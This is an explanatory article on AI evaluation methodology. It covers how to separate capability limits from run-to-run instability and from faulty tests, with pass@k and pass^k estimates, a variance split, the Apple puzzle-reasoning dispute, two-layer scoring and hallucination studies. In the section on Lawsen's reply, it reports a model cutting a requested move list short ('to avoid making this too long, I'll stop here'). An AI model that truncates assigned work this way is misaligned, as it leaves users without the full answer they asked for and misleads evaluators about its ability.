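# Capability limits and behavioural instability: how evaluators tell apart the causes of an AI system's wrong answers

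## What a wrong answer can and cannot show

Developers, buyers and regulators get much of what they know about AI systems' abilities from evaluations. In an evaluation, a system attempts a set of tasks, a scorer (a program, another AI model or a person) marks each answer right or wrong, and the share of right answers is the system's score. Most of these systems are large language models, or agents, in which a language model also calls tools and takes actions. A language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from candidates weighted by probability, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A run is one complete attempt at one task, and public leaderboards often include only one run per task.

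A wrong answer can have three causes. The system may have a *capability limit*, meaning it fails the task even when given a fair chance to succeed. It may show *behavioural instability*, meaning it can do the task but fails on some runs, wordings or stretches of work for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Or the test may be at fault. The answer key may be wrong, the instructions may allow two readings, or the scorer may reject a right answer because its format is unexpected. The harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and limits, may also stop a run too early.

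Assigning a failure to the wrong cause, called misattribution, has practical consequences. A developer who mistakes instability for a capability limit will spend money teaching a model what it can already do. In a test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, the same misattribution makes a system look harmless even though anyone willing to run it a hundred times could get it to succeed.

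Most disputes are about what counts as "a fair chance". *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that the same model can score anywhere from near zero to about 90%, depending on how evaluators format the questions, whether they ask for step-by-step reasoning and how long they let the answers run. The score therefore reflects the test setup as well as the model.

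### Competence and performance

Linguists have used a related distinction since the 1960s. In *Methodological Preliminaries*, Chomsky (1965) called a speaker's knowledge of a language competence and the actual use of language in concrete situations performance. He took linguistic theory to describe an ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly and uses it without lapses of memory or attention. He listed errors, "random or characteristic", among the things that make performance differ from competence, so on his account even a habitual error does not by itself prove that the speaker lacks the knowledge.

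Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to AI. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge. To tell such cases apart, psychologists remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure goes away. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, perhaps only because they control their hands poorly. When experimenters instead put on puppet shows in which objects floated without support, the infants stared longer, as if surprised. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers never speak English, but the shape of their vocal tract might explain that, so researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never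 acquired the syntax, which makes it safer to conclude that the ability itself was missing.

The word "knowledge" is contested when applied to language models, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without it. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task; competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They object that researchers mostly apply the distinction in one direction, doubting that a good score proves competence but accepting that a bad score shows a lack of it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly objects to both inferences, because different inner states can produce the same behaviour.

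The form of a question is one of several obstacles that can keep a language model's performance from matching its competence. An evaluator can ask a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which comparing probabilities often gave better results, presumably because judging grammar is an extra task on top of tracking it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) had proposed on similar grounds that a model's competence lies in its probabilities and its performance in its answers to prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to psychological tests, where a model that cannot produce the required answer format may still assign the right completion a higher probability. An evaluator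 who sees only the finished text cannot use this method, because it requires access to the probabilities.

A model can also fail a problem because it has too little computation, and solve the same problem when it is allowed more reasoning text. Mechanisms inside a network can interfere with one another too. In small networks learning modular addition, researchers found that memorised answers could still cause errors after a general method was in place. Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair. In one study of nested sentences, only the people received instructions, practice and feedback. When a later researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

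This line of defence is risky because "ideal conditions" can be defined too broadly. Models that solved letter-string analogies did worse once researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to draw analogies. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a code interpreter. If everything a system lacks may count as an outside obstacle, no failure could ever show a capability limit. To avoid this, Millière and Rathkopf propose a test based on mechanism, in which a cause of failure is external to the competence if it lies in parts of the system that do not explain its successes. Evaluators seldom know the mechanism well enough to apply that test. Firestone's procedure requires less knowledge, since evaluators need only supply the missing condition and run the task again.

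A wrong answer may show only a narrow limit. Models are known for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", for example. They receive text in chunks called tokens, and may receive this word as "str", "aw" and "berry". The failure shows a limit in reading letters out of tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares it to a limit of perception and warns against drawing strong conclusions from it about the model's reasoning.

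### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error distinguish failures to carry out a plan from failures in the plan itself. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action that was not what the person intended. In his example, he means to stop at the fish store but follows his familiar route home and arrives without fish. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, contrasts slips and lapses of memory with mistakes, in which the actions follow the plan but the plan is inadequate. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while a junior doctor who gets a dose wrong because they don't know that kidney patients need a different one has made a mistake.

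Slips correspond roughly to behavioural instability, and the junior doctor's kind of mistake to a capability limit. But Reason also counts misapplying a normally good rule as a mistake, and someone who does that may well be able to do the task. In psychology, a slip presupposes an intention, whereas an evaluator who calls a language model's error a slip needs to claim only that the system can do the task and this time did not.

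Reason also lists the belief that errors are random among the myths about error, which matters to anyone reading test results. British studies of trains that passed a red signal found that a very large share of the cases occurred at relatively few signals, which points to badly placed signals more than to bad drivers. Norman's "mode errors" also recur. A person who thinks a text editor is in typing mode when it is in command mode can destroy the manuscript by typing the word "edit", and will do so again for as long as they mistake the mode.

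Chance can cause both failure and success. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason describes a pedestrian who is hit by falling space debris. The pedestrian fails to cross the street but has made no error, and a system that fails because of a broken test is in much the same position. Reason adds that a sliced golf ball that bounces off a tree and onto the green hardly counts as correct performance. The same applies to a lucky guess on a multiple-choice test.

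### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each answer ten questions, with ten runs per question, and both score 60%. Model A gets six questions right on every run and the other four wrong on every run. Model B gets each question right on six of its ten runs. The average score does not show this large difference, but two estimators do.

The older of them comes from tests of code-writing models, where one working program among many attempts can be all that a user needs. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it for OpenAI's model Codex on 164 programming problems. For customer service, where an agent must get the same request right every time, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.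 If c of n runs at a task succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The evaluator then averages over all tasks.

Model B's ten runs contain 120 different sets of three. Four of these sets contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 0.967, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.167. For model A, every set of three is either all correct or all wrong, depending on the question, so both measures stay at 0.60.

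| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@3 | 0.60 | 0.967 |
| pass^3 | 0.60 | 0.167 |
| pass^3 divided by average score | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Variance between questions | 0.24 | 0 |
| Variance within questions | 0 | 0.24 |

A simpler but biased method uses the success rate of 0.6 directly, which gives 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 for pass@3 and 0.6³ = 0.216 for pass^3. Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased for pass@k. With few runs, the method underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k on average.

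The ratio in the fourth row of the table comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages and uses the ratio to measure robustness. The ratio only partly separates steadiness from accuracy. For a system with the same success rate p on every task, the ratio at k = 3 equals p², so it rises with accuracy. Outcome consistency, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), is another measure of steadiness over repeated runs.

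Real systems fall between A and B. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, as model B is, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always succeeded or always failed on each task, its pass^8 would have been 61%. So the tasks varied a good deal in difficulty for GPT-4o, and on many of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

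### Splitting the variance

The table's last two rows express the same contrast as a division of variance. Code a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and a score of 0.6 has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for both models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this total by a standard theorem, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the question averages + average variance within a question

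Model A averages 1 on six questions and 0 on the other four, so its question averages have a variance of 0.24, and its score on each question is the same in every run. Model B averages 0.6 on every question, so all the variance is between runs on the same question, where it is also 0.24. Error-incoherence, the share of a system's total error that comes from variance between runs, uses the same kind of split.

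The split requires repeated runs, because with one run per question the two models could produce identical records of six right and four wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that without replication, nobody can separate a model's peculiar weakness on one question from run-to-run noise. Even with ten runs per question, some noise remains. A model with a true success rate of 0.6 on every question would not get exactly six out of ten right on each, and this chance variation alone would add about 0.02 to the apparent variance between questions. Wang's estimators correct for this.

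The size of the within-question part depends on the test. According to the Stanford chapter, it should be small where answers are simply right or wrong, because most models answer such questions the same way every time. Wang's data suggest otherwise for problems that call for long reasoning. With 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the noise from repeated answers was around twice the noise from the choice of questions. But that figure is for the difference between two models' scores. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting their scores cancels much of the effect of difficulty. The figure therefore does not show that most of a single model's variance comes from unsteadiness.

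### Why variance does not name the cause

The numbers are not enough to establish that model A cannot do four of the questions, or that model B can do all ten but is unstable, though they are compatible with both claims.

A system that picks at random among four options has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 0.944, chance of at least one right answer in ten runs. All of its variance lies within questions and none between them, as with model B. An evaluator can detect the guessing from its average score of about 25% and its pass^3 below 0.02, but only by comparing these results with what chance would produce. A high pass@k on a multiple-choice test is therefore almost no evidence of ability.

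Blind luck helps much less with code. Chen and colleagues' problems came with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a random string of symbols will not pass them. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. One of the problems had a success rate of 0.005 per run, at which a hundred runs yield at least one success about 39% of the time. Someone who can check every output automatically can reasonably call that an unreliable ability, while someone who has to rely on a single answer may see it as a limit with rare exceptions. The result also depends on the temperature the evaluator chooses, which controls how random the model's draws are. For one of the smaller models in the study, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety helps when only one of many attempts has to succeed.

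Consistency misleads in the opposite direction. Suppose a test tells a system to mark the false statement in each group. The system can tell true from false, but it overlooks the word "false" and marks a true statement every time. Its pass@10 is zero and its answers never vary, just like model A's on its four failed questions, yet a clearer instruction might fix the failure at once. This is a consistent error, meaning the same wrong answer on nearly every run of a task. The Stanford chapter compares it to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes its readings reliable but inaccurate.

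Faults in the test can produce either pattern. A wrong answer key causes every correct run to be scored as a failure, which looks like a capability limit. Yao and colleagues guarded against a similar fault while building τ-bench. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task with a success rate at or near zero for ambiguous instructions. Their scorer can also be too lenient. It compares the final state of a database with the correct one and looks for the required information in the agent's replies, so an agent that processed a customer's return without the confirmation that the shop's policy requires could still pass. Another language model plays the customer, and its messages also vary from run to run, which may account for some of GPT-4o's fall from 61% to 25%.

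An inconsistent scorer can make a system look unstable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges classify 141 responses as safe or unsafe, using five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The judges' disagreement about particular responses accounted for 44% of the total variance, and prompt wording for 4%. The responses were fixed, so none of that disagreement came from instability in the models that wrote them. The 44% figure is very uncertain, because it rises to 87% under a different statistical model and depends heavily on borderline cases, about 6% of the responses. But an evaluator using a single judge could not have detected the disagreement at all.

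### Slips and guesses

Educational testing has a compact model for reasoning back from an answer to its cause. Let K be the probability that the system knows how to do a question, s the probability that it slips when it does know, and g the probability that it guesses right when it does not. Then

P(correct) = K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g

Suppose the probability that a system knows how to do a question is K = 0.8. When it knows, it slips with probability s = 0.1, and when it doesn't, it guesses correctly with probability g = 0.25. The system then answers correctly with probability 0.72 + 0.05, or 0.77. The remaining 0.23 consists of 0.08 from slips and 0.15 from failed guesses. One wrong answer therefore lowers the probability that the system knows from 80% to 0.08/0.23, or about 35%, so about one wrong answer in three would still come from a system that can do the question.

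The average score does not determine the three quantities. A score of 0.77 could come from a system that always knows the answer but slips 23% of the time, or from one that never slips, knows 69% of the answers and guesses the rest. Repeating the same question helps, provided that the slips are independent of one another and so are the guesses. The probability that the system knows the answer but gets it wrong twice is then 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, and the probability that it does not know and gets it wrong twice is 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1125. After two wrong answers, there is therefore a 7% chance that it knows. After a third, the chance is below 1%. After one wrong and one right answer, it is 66%.

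The probability of a slip falls from 35% to 7% only if slips on different runs are independent. Suppose instead that they share a cause, such as a misleading phrase in the prompt, so that a system that slips once slips on every run. If a system that does not know the answer also repeats its first guess, a second wrong answer leaves the probability at 35%. If it guesses afresh each time, the probability rises to 42%, because a guessing system has some chance of being right on the second run and a slipping system has none. After ten wrong answers the probability would be 88%, whereas the same ten answers would look like proof of a capability limit if slips were independent.

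Repeating the same prompt cannot settle which assumption holds, because the suspected cause is present in every run. An evaluator has to vary something the runs share, such as the wording, the answer format, the length limit or the scorer. If the system still fails after these changes, a shared slip becomes a less likely explanation and the 7% estimate becomes more accurate.

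## Answers cut off before the end: the dispute over Apple's puzzle study

A run can end before the system has given its answer, and a scorer that checks only the answer will record an ordinary failure. In June 2025, this problem became part of a public argument about whether language models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. It reported that their accuracy fell to almost zero once puzzles passed a certain size. The Apple team interpreted the collapse as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning. Critics replied that the models had reached their output limit or stopped writing before they finished, and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

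### Four puzzles and a collapse

The team preferred puzzles to mathematics exams because exam questions may already be in a model's training data, and because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

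Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. For experiments that measured only accuracy, the team added OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each run could use up to 64,000 tokens. The team analysed 25 runs per model at each puzzle size, keeping only those in the requested format. A simulator then replayed the model's list of moves. A run passed if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal position, even if the solution was longer than necessary.

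On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on mid-sized puzzles, but on the largest the accuracy of both fell to near zero. When the team compared pass@k at equal token budgets, both kinds of model still failed on the largest puzzles, regardless of how many attempts or how much computation they were given. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

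Two further findings made the team doubt that the token limit alone explained the failures. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were mostly far below the limit. And when the prompt contained an algorithm for solving the puzzle, accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same size. The evidence from this second finding is stronger for Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. The Hanoi prompt gave the standard recursive procedure, so the model only had to carry it out. The Checker Jumping prompt gave a procedure that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to do most of the search.

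All these models date from around the start of 2025, and their developers have since released several generations of successors. The exact puzzle sizes at which the older models failed are now of historical interest.

### Lawsen's reply

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied on 10 June, in a text that the language model Claude Opus mostly wrote. One of his objections concerned length. The number of moves in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with every disc. To move N discs, the player moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then

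M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(N) = 2^N − 1

Ten discs therefore take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write one move. The table below applies his estimate to the 64,000-token limit and shows where the Apple team found the first illegal move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Share of the limit | First illegal move |
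|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | around 40 to 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | around 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | sometimes before 50 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | |

From thirteen discs upwards a complete list does not fit, so no model could have passed, whatever it knew.

Lawsen also argued that models sometimes stop on purpose. Someone who repeated the experiment and posted the results on Twitter had found a model writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Such a run would score zero, the same as a run with an illegal move, so evaluators could not tell from the score whether the model was unable to solve the puzzle or had stopped writing.

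His objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The Apple team had tested puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three, and those puzzles have no solution. A model that recognised this would still have scored zero. The team could easily have caught the fault in advance. With six pairs, the twelve people and the boat can each be on one of two banks, which makes 2^13, or 8,192, arrangements. A computer can search all of them almost instantly.

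Blocks World had a milder fault. According to Lawsen's quotation of the prompt, the team asked for the minimum sequence of moves, but its simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the prompt attempted a harder task than the one the team scored. The revised version of the Apple paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

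Lawsen then changed the form of answer he asked for. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a short Lua program that prints the solution for fifteen discs. He reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he had run too few trials for the result to be statistically reliable.

### How well the reply stands up

The length objection fails at eight discs, where the reasoning models were already collapsing, because a full list of moves takes up about 4% of the limit. The prompt also told models to include the complete list in their reasoning, but even two copies would fit for puzzles of up to eleven discs.

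Lawsen's first version reached a different result because it wrongly assumed that a model writes out the whole list again after every move, so that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, six discs take about 20,000 tokens and seven take about 81,000, which puts the limit almost exactly where the models collapsed. Commenters pointed out that the models did not write this way. (The first version also claimed to count five tokens per move, while its formulas used ten.) In the corrected version, the limit falls at twelve or thirteen discs, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before it. He kept his conclusion but now explains the collapse by arguing that the models chose to stop early.

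Choosing to stop early does not explain the errors that the Apple team recorded. A correct list that breaks off early contains only legal moves, but these lists contained illegal moves, typically within the first fifty when the puzzle had eight discs. In River Crossing with three pairs, the first error came as early as the fourth move, although the full solution takes only eleven moves and is too short for a model to need to save space.

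A weaker form of the objection is harder to dismiss. A model that predicts a very long answer might reason less, write down moves without checking them, and make avoidable mistakes. That would fit the drop in reasoning near the point of collapse. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation organisation METR, quoted in The Decoder, saw the drop as good judgement, because the models were looking for alternatives to thousands of error-prone steps. The Apple team saw it as a limit on how far the models could increase their reasoning effort. The token counts are compatible with both interpretations.

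The program that Lawsen asked for shows that the models could state the procedure, which is among the best-known exercises in programming, but not that they could carry it out. The Apple team had already supplied the procedure in the prompt and found that performance still collapsed at the same point. Together, the two results suggest that the difficulty was in carrying out the procedure, which requires keeping track of the discs over hundreds of moves.

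The team also tested whether randomness in the model's word choices caused the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable next token. It failed completely at eight discs, whereas with the usual randomness it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disc runs and failed completely only at nine. Randomness therefore helped slightly, which rules out the explanation that the most probable tokens were right throughout and unlucky draws spoiled the answer. But with the usual randomness, R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle on some runs and not others, which fits the definition of behavioural instability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was uneven in another way, sometimes getting through more than a hundred moves with ten discs yet failing before the fiftieth with twelve.

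In the revised paper, the team dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain the second change by saying that the puzzle's dynamics shift at six pairs. This understates the problem, because the puzzle has no solution at that size. They add, correctly, that most models had already failed at three pairs.

Lawsen later said that his reply had been a joke full of errors and that its popularity had startled him, according to The Decoder. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took this as a reason to dismiss the reply. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he concluded that Apple's finding still looked basically correct. The evidence supports him for Tower of Hanoi at eight to ten discs, but the River Crossing objection rests on arithmetic, so it holds whatever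 Lawsen intended.

### Follow-up experiments

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) applied Firestone's procedure of removing the suspected obstacle, in this case the length of the answer. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached in the last one. They tested each puzzle size from three to ten discs ten times. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns in a dialogue, problems began at four discs. In most of those runs, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

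Short requests add a new difficulty, because the model must work out from a half-finished position which part of the procedure comes next. But they remove nearly all the pressure to abbreviate, and performance did not improve much.

By contrast, when the same experimenters tested Gemini on River Crossing, using only solvable puzzles, it reliably solved even those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. That early failure was therefore a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

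Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested another possible cause of failure, the need to remember where the discs are. They first repeated the original task with up to eight discs and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No run hit the limit, and accuracy collapsed as before. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a simulated game, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. The models failed at smaller sizes than before and kept returning to positions they had already visited. When they did this with eight discs, they repeated a sequence of moves they had already tried from that position about 40% of the time.

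Su and colleagues ran each condition only once per model, and they gave the simulated game only to the ordinary models. The looping looks like a consistent error, but a second run from the same starting position might have gone differently.

Newer tests have found the same kind of decline. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) shuffled the labels on the discs so that a memorised solution would not work. It still found a collapse, which it attributes to an accumulation of small random errors. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and reports a sharp collapse as they grow. *LEAD* (2026) improves on the scoring by giving the model the optimal strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and requiring it to write down each move and the resulting position. An evaluator can then see whether the model chose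 the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, Sol and Opus, on circuit problems that need a growing number of steps. At a depth of 15, without tools, Sol solved ten out of ten and Opus six. Accuracy collapsed at greater depths, and failed requests were not the cause, because every request had completed. When the models could write and run code, both solved all ten of the shallower problems and were much more accurate on the deeper ones.

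The deepest disagreement in the original dispute was over whether a fair test should include such tools. Chan asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. The Apple team compared tools to software in a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Each is right about a different system. A company that will deploy a model with a code interpreter learns little from its failure to list 255 moves by hand, but someone who wants to know how many steps the model can carry out reliably on its own learns a good deal from it.

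### Recording how a run ended

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, propose a two-layer scoring report that can prevent part of this confusion. The first layer is the execution state, meaning how the run ended, and the evaluator settles it before anyone judges the answer. It covers why the output stopped, whether an answer appeared, whether a program could read it, and how long the output was. The second layer contains the verdict (correct, wrong or ambiguous), who or what did the scoring, and which outputs they examined.

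The two layers separate three kinds of output that a plain accuracy score groups together. A model may reach its output cap, the maximum number of tokens it can write, before it gives an answer. It may finish normally but leave nothing the program can read as an answer. Or it may finish with a readable answer that is wrong. An evaluator can let the model continue in the first case, but in the third the answer needs to be checked or revised.

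Yang and Hou tried the method on 2,550 outputs from five configurations, three using models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two using models from DeepSeek. The questions were 150 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and 150 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In every prompt, they asked for the reasoning first and the final answer on the last line, so an output that hit the cap would usually be missing its answer. They set the temperature to zero and switched off the models' thinking modes.

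| Models and questions | Cap | Outputs | Cut off without an answer | Finished without a readable answer | Answer available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 2,048 | 450 | 49 | 3 | 398 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 2,048 | 300 | 5 | 2 | 293 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 8,192 | 300 | 0 | 1 | 299 |
| Qwen, ARC | either | 450 | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| DeepSeek, ARC | either | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The same cap of 2,048 tokens cut off about 11% of Qwen's MATH outputs, under 2% of DeepSeek's, and none of the ARC outputs from either family. An automatic scorer marked 77 of Qwen's 450 MATH outputs as not correct, but 49 of those 77 (64%) contained no answer. Reading Qwen's score of 82.9% as the share of problems it could solve would mean treating those 49 as capability limits without evidence.

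It would be just as wrong to assume that all 49 would have reached a right answer. Five DeepSeek outputs had also hit the lower cap, and when Yang and Hou ran the same questions with a cap of 8,192 tokens, all five finished, three with the right answer and two with a wrong one. This is a very small sample, drawn from only four questions. Yang and Hou did not run Qwen on MATH at the higher cap, so we don't know how its 49 outputs would have ended.

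Yang and Hou ran each condition only once, so they could not separate the effect of the cap from ordinary variation between runs. Even at temperature zero, a hosted model does not always produce the same output. On ARC, two Qwen answers went from wrong to right when the cap was lowered, and Yang and Hou warn against reading that as a benefit of shorter limits.

Recording execution states would have settled only part of the Apple dispute. It would have separated lists of moves that hit the 64,000-token limit from lists that ended earlier. But if a model wrote forty legal moves in the requested format and then stopped on its own, the run would have ended normally with a readable answer, and the evaluator would have classed it as an ordinary wrong answer. To catch such cases, the evaluator would also have to record whether every move up to the end was legal. Someone would still have to check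 before the test that the puzzle had a solution, because a record of how a run ended can't show that.

### A ranking that reversed after re-grading

The second layer of the report matters because the verdict can change while the output stays the same. On MATH at the 2,048-token cap, the automatic scorer gave DeepSeek 75.0% and Qwen 82.9%, a gap of 7.89 percentage points. The scorer used fixed rules to decide whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent, and Yang and Hou suspected that it had rejected some right answers written in an unexpected form. They sent 164 suspected cases, 24 from Qwen and 140 from DeepSeek (70 from each cap), to three language models acting as judges. The judges received the problem, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the name of the model that had written it.

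When Yang and Hou counted an answer as right only if all three judges accepted it, DeepSeek moved ahead of Qwen by 6.89 points. Their published totals imply that the judges accepted 53 of DeepSeek's 70 answers at the lower cap and 13 of Qwen's 24, which raises DeepSeek's score to 92.7% and Qwen's to 85.8%.

Yang and Hou attribute the reversal to both the automatic scorer and the selection of cases. The scorer was probably biased against DeepSeek's way of writing answers, given how many rejected answers the judges accepted. But the size of the reversal also depends on which outputs the judges saw. They re-graded 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures at that cap (93%) and 24 of Qwen's 77 (31%). Re-grading answers marked wrong can only raise a score, so DeepSeek could have gained up to 23.3 points and Qwen no more than 5.3. Nobody re-checked the answers that the scorer had marked as right, which might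 include errors in the other direction.

The judges can also be wrong. They classified all 100 control answers correctly and gave identical verdicts on about 91% of all the items they saw, but language models can share the same mistakes. Requiring all three judges to agree left 25 of the 164 suspected cases ambiguous, and Yang and Hou counted those as wrong. A two-to-one majority left only one ambiguous. DeepSeek's lead was 6.89 points under both rules and 6.00 with a single judge.

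Most of the difference in coverage comes from the cap. The judges never saw 53 of Qwen's failures, and 49 of those were unfinished outputs with no answer to grade. The other four had either hit the cap after giving an answer or finished without a readable one, and the full Qwen texts were no longer available. Even if the judges had accepted all four, DeepSeek would still have led by 6.0 points. At the 8,192-token cap, DeepSeek's re-graded score works out at 94.0%. Qwen would regain the lead if at least 38 of its 49 unfinished outputs ended correctly at that cap and its other answers stayed the same.

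## Knowing a fact and still answering wrongly

Even when a run finishes normally, the answer is readable and the scorer is sound, the answer to a factual question can be wrong. The evaluator then has to find out whether the model lacks the fact or has it but failed to produce it. Researchers call both cases hallucination, but the remedies differ. A model that lacks the fact has to look it up or decline to answer, whereas one that has it may only need a different prompt.

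### Separating ignorance from error

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues tested whether a model knew a fact by asking it the same question repeatedly. They used three small models and started with 30,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (real Google searches). Each model answered every question six times, once with its most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. A model counted as knowing the fact if all six answers contained the right one, and as not knowing it if none did. The team excluded the questions that fell in between, about 5% of the total.

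The team then asked about the known facts again, using one of four altered prompts. The mildest told the model to be accurate and factual. In another, an invented character, such as a nervous grandmother, pleaded for help. A third told a story, with typing errors, about a student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. The harshest gave three worked examples with false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. The models got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong, depending on the prompt, model and collection. Even the mildest prompt caused errors. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be accurate.

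The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published counts, give the share of each model's errors that concerned facts it knew.

| Model and questions | Known facts missed, mildest prompt | Known facts missed, harshest prompt | Share of errors, mildest prompt | Share of errors, harshest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 4.0% | 15.9% | 8.4% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 5.3% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 18.5% |
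| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 18.3% | 9.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 8.2% | 23.5% | 4.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 11.9% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 21.8% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

By this count, about three quarters or more of the errors come from missing knowledge. On Natural Questions, the models got known facts wrong more often, but these errors made up a smaller share of the total because the models had the knowledge to answer far fewer of the questions. Gemma had it for about 7,900 questions and lacked it for about 13,800.

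The count probably overstates ignorance somewhat. The scorer accepted only an exact match within the first five tokens, so a correct answer worded differently counted as wrong. The shares also depend on the assumption that a model would have failed the unknown questions under the altered prompts too. The three milder prompts included one worked example, while the knowledge test included three, so part of these prompts' effect may come from having fewer examples.

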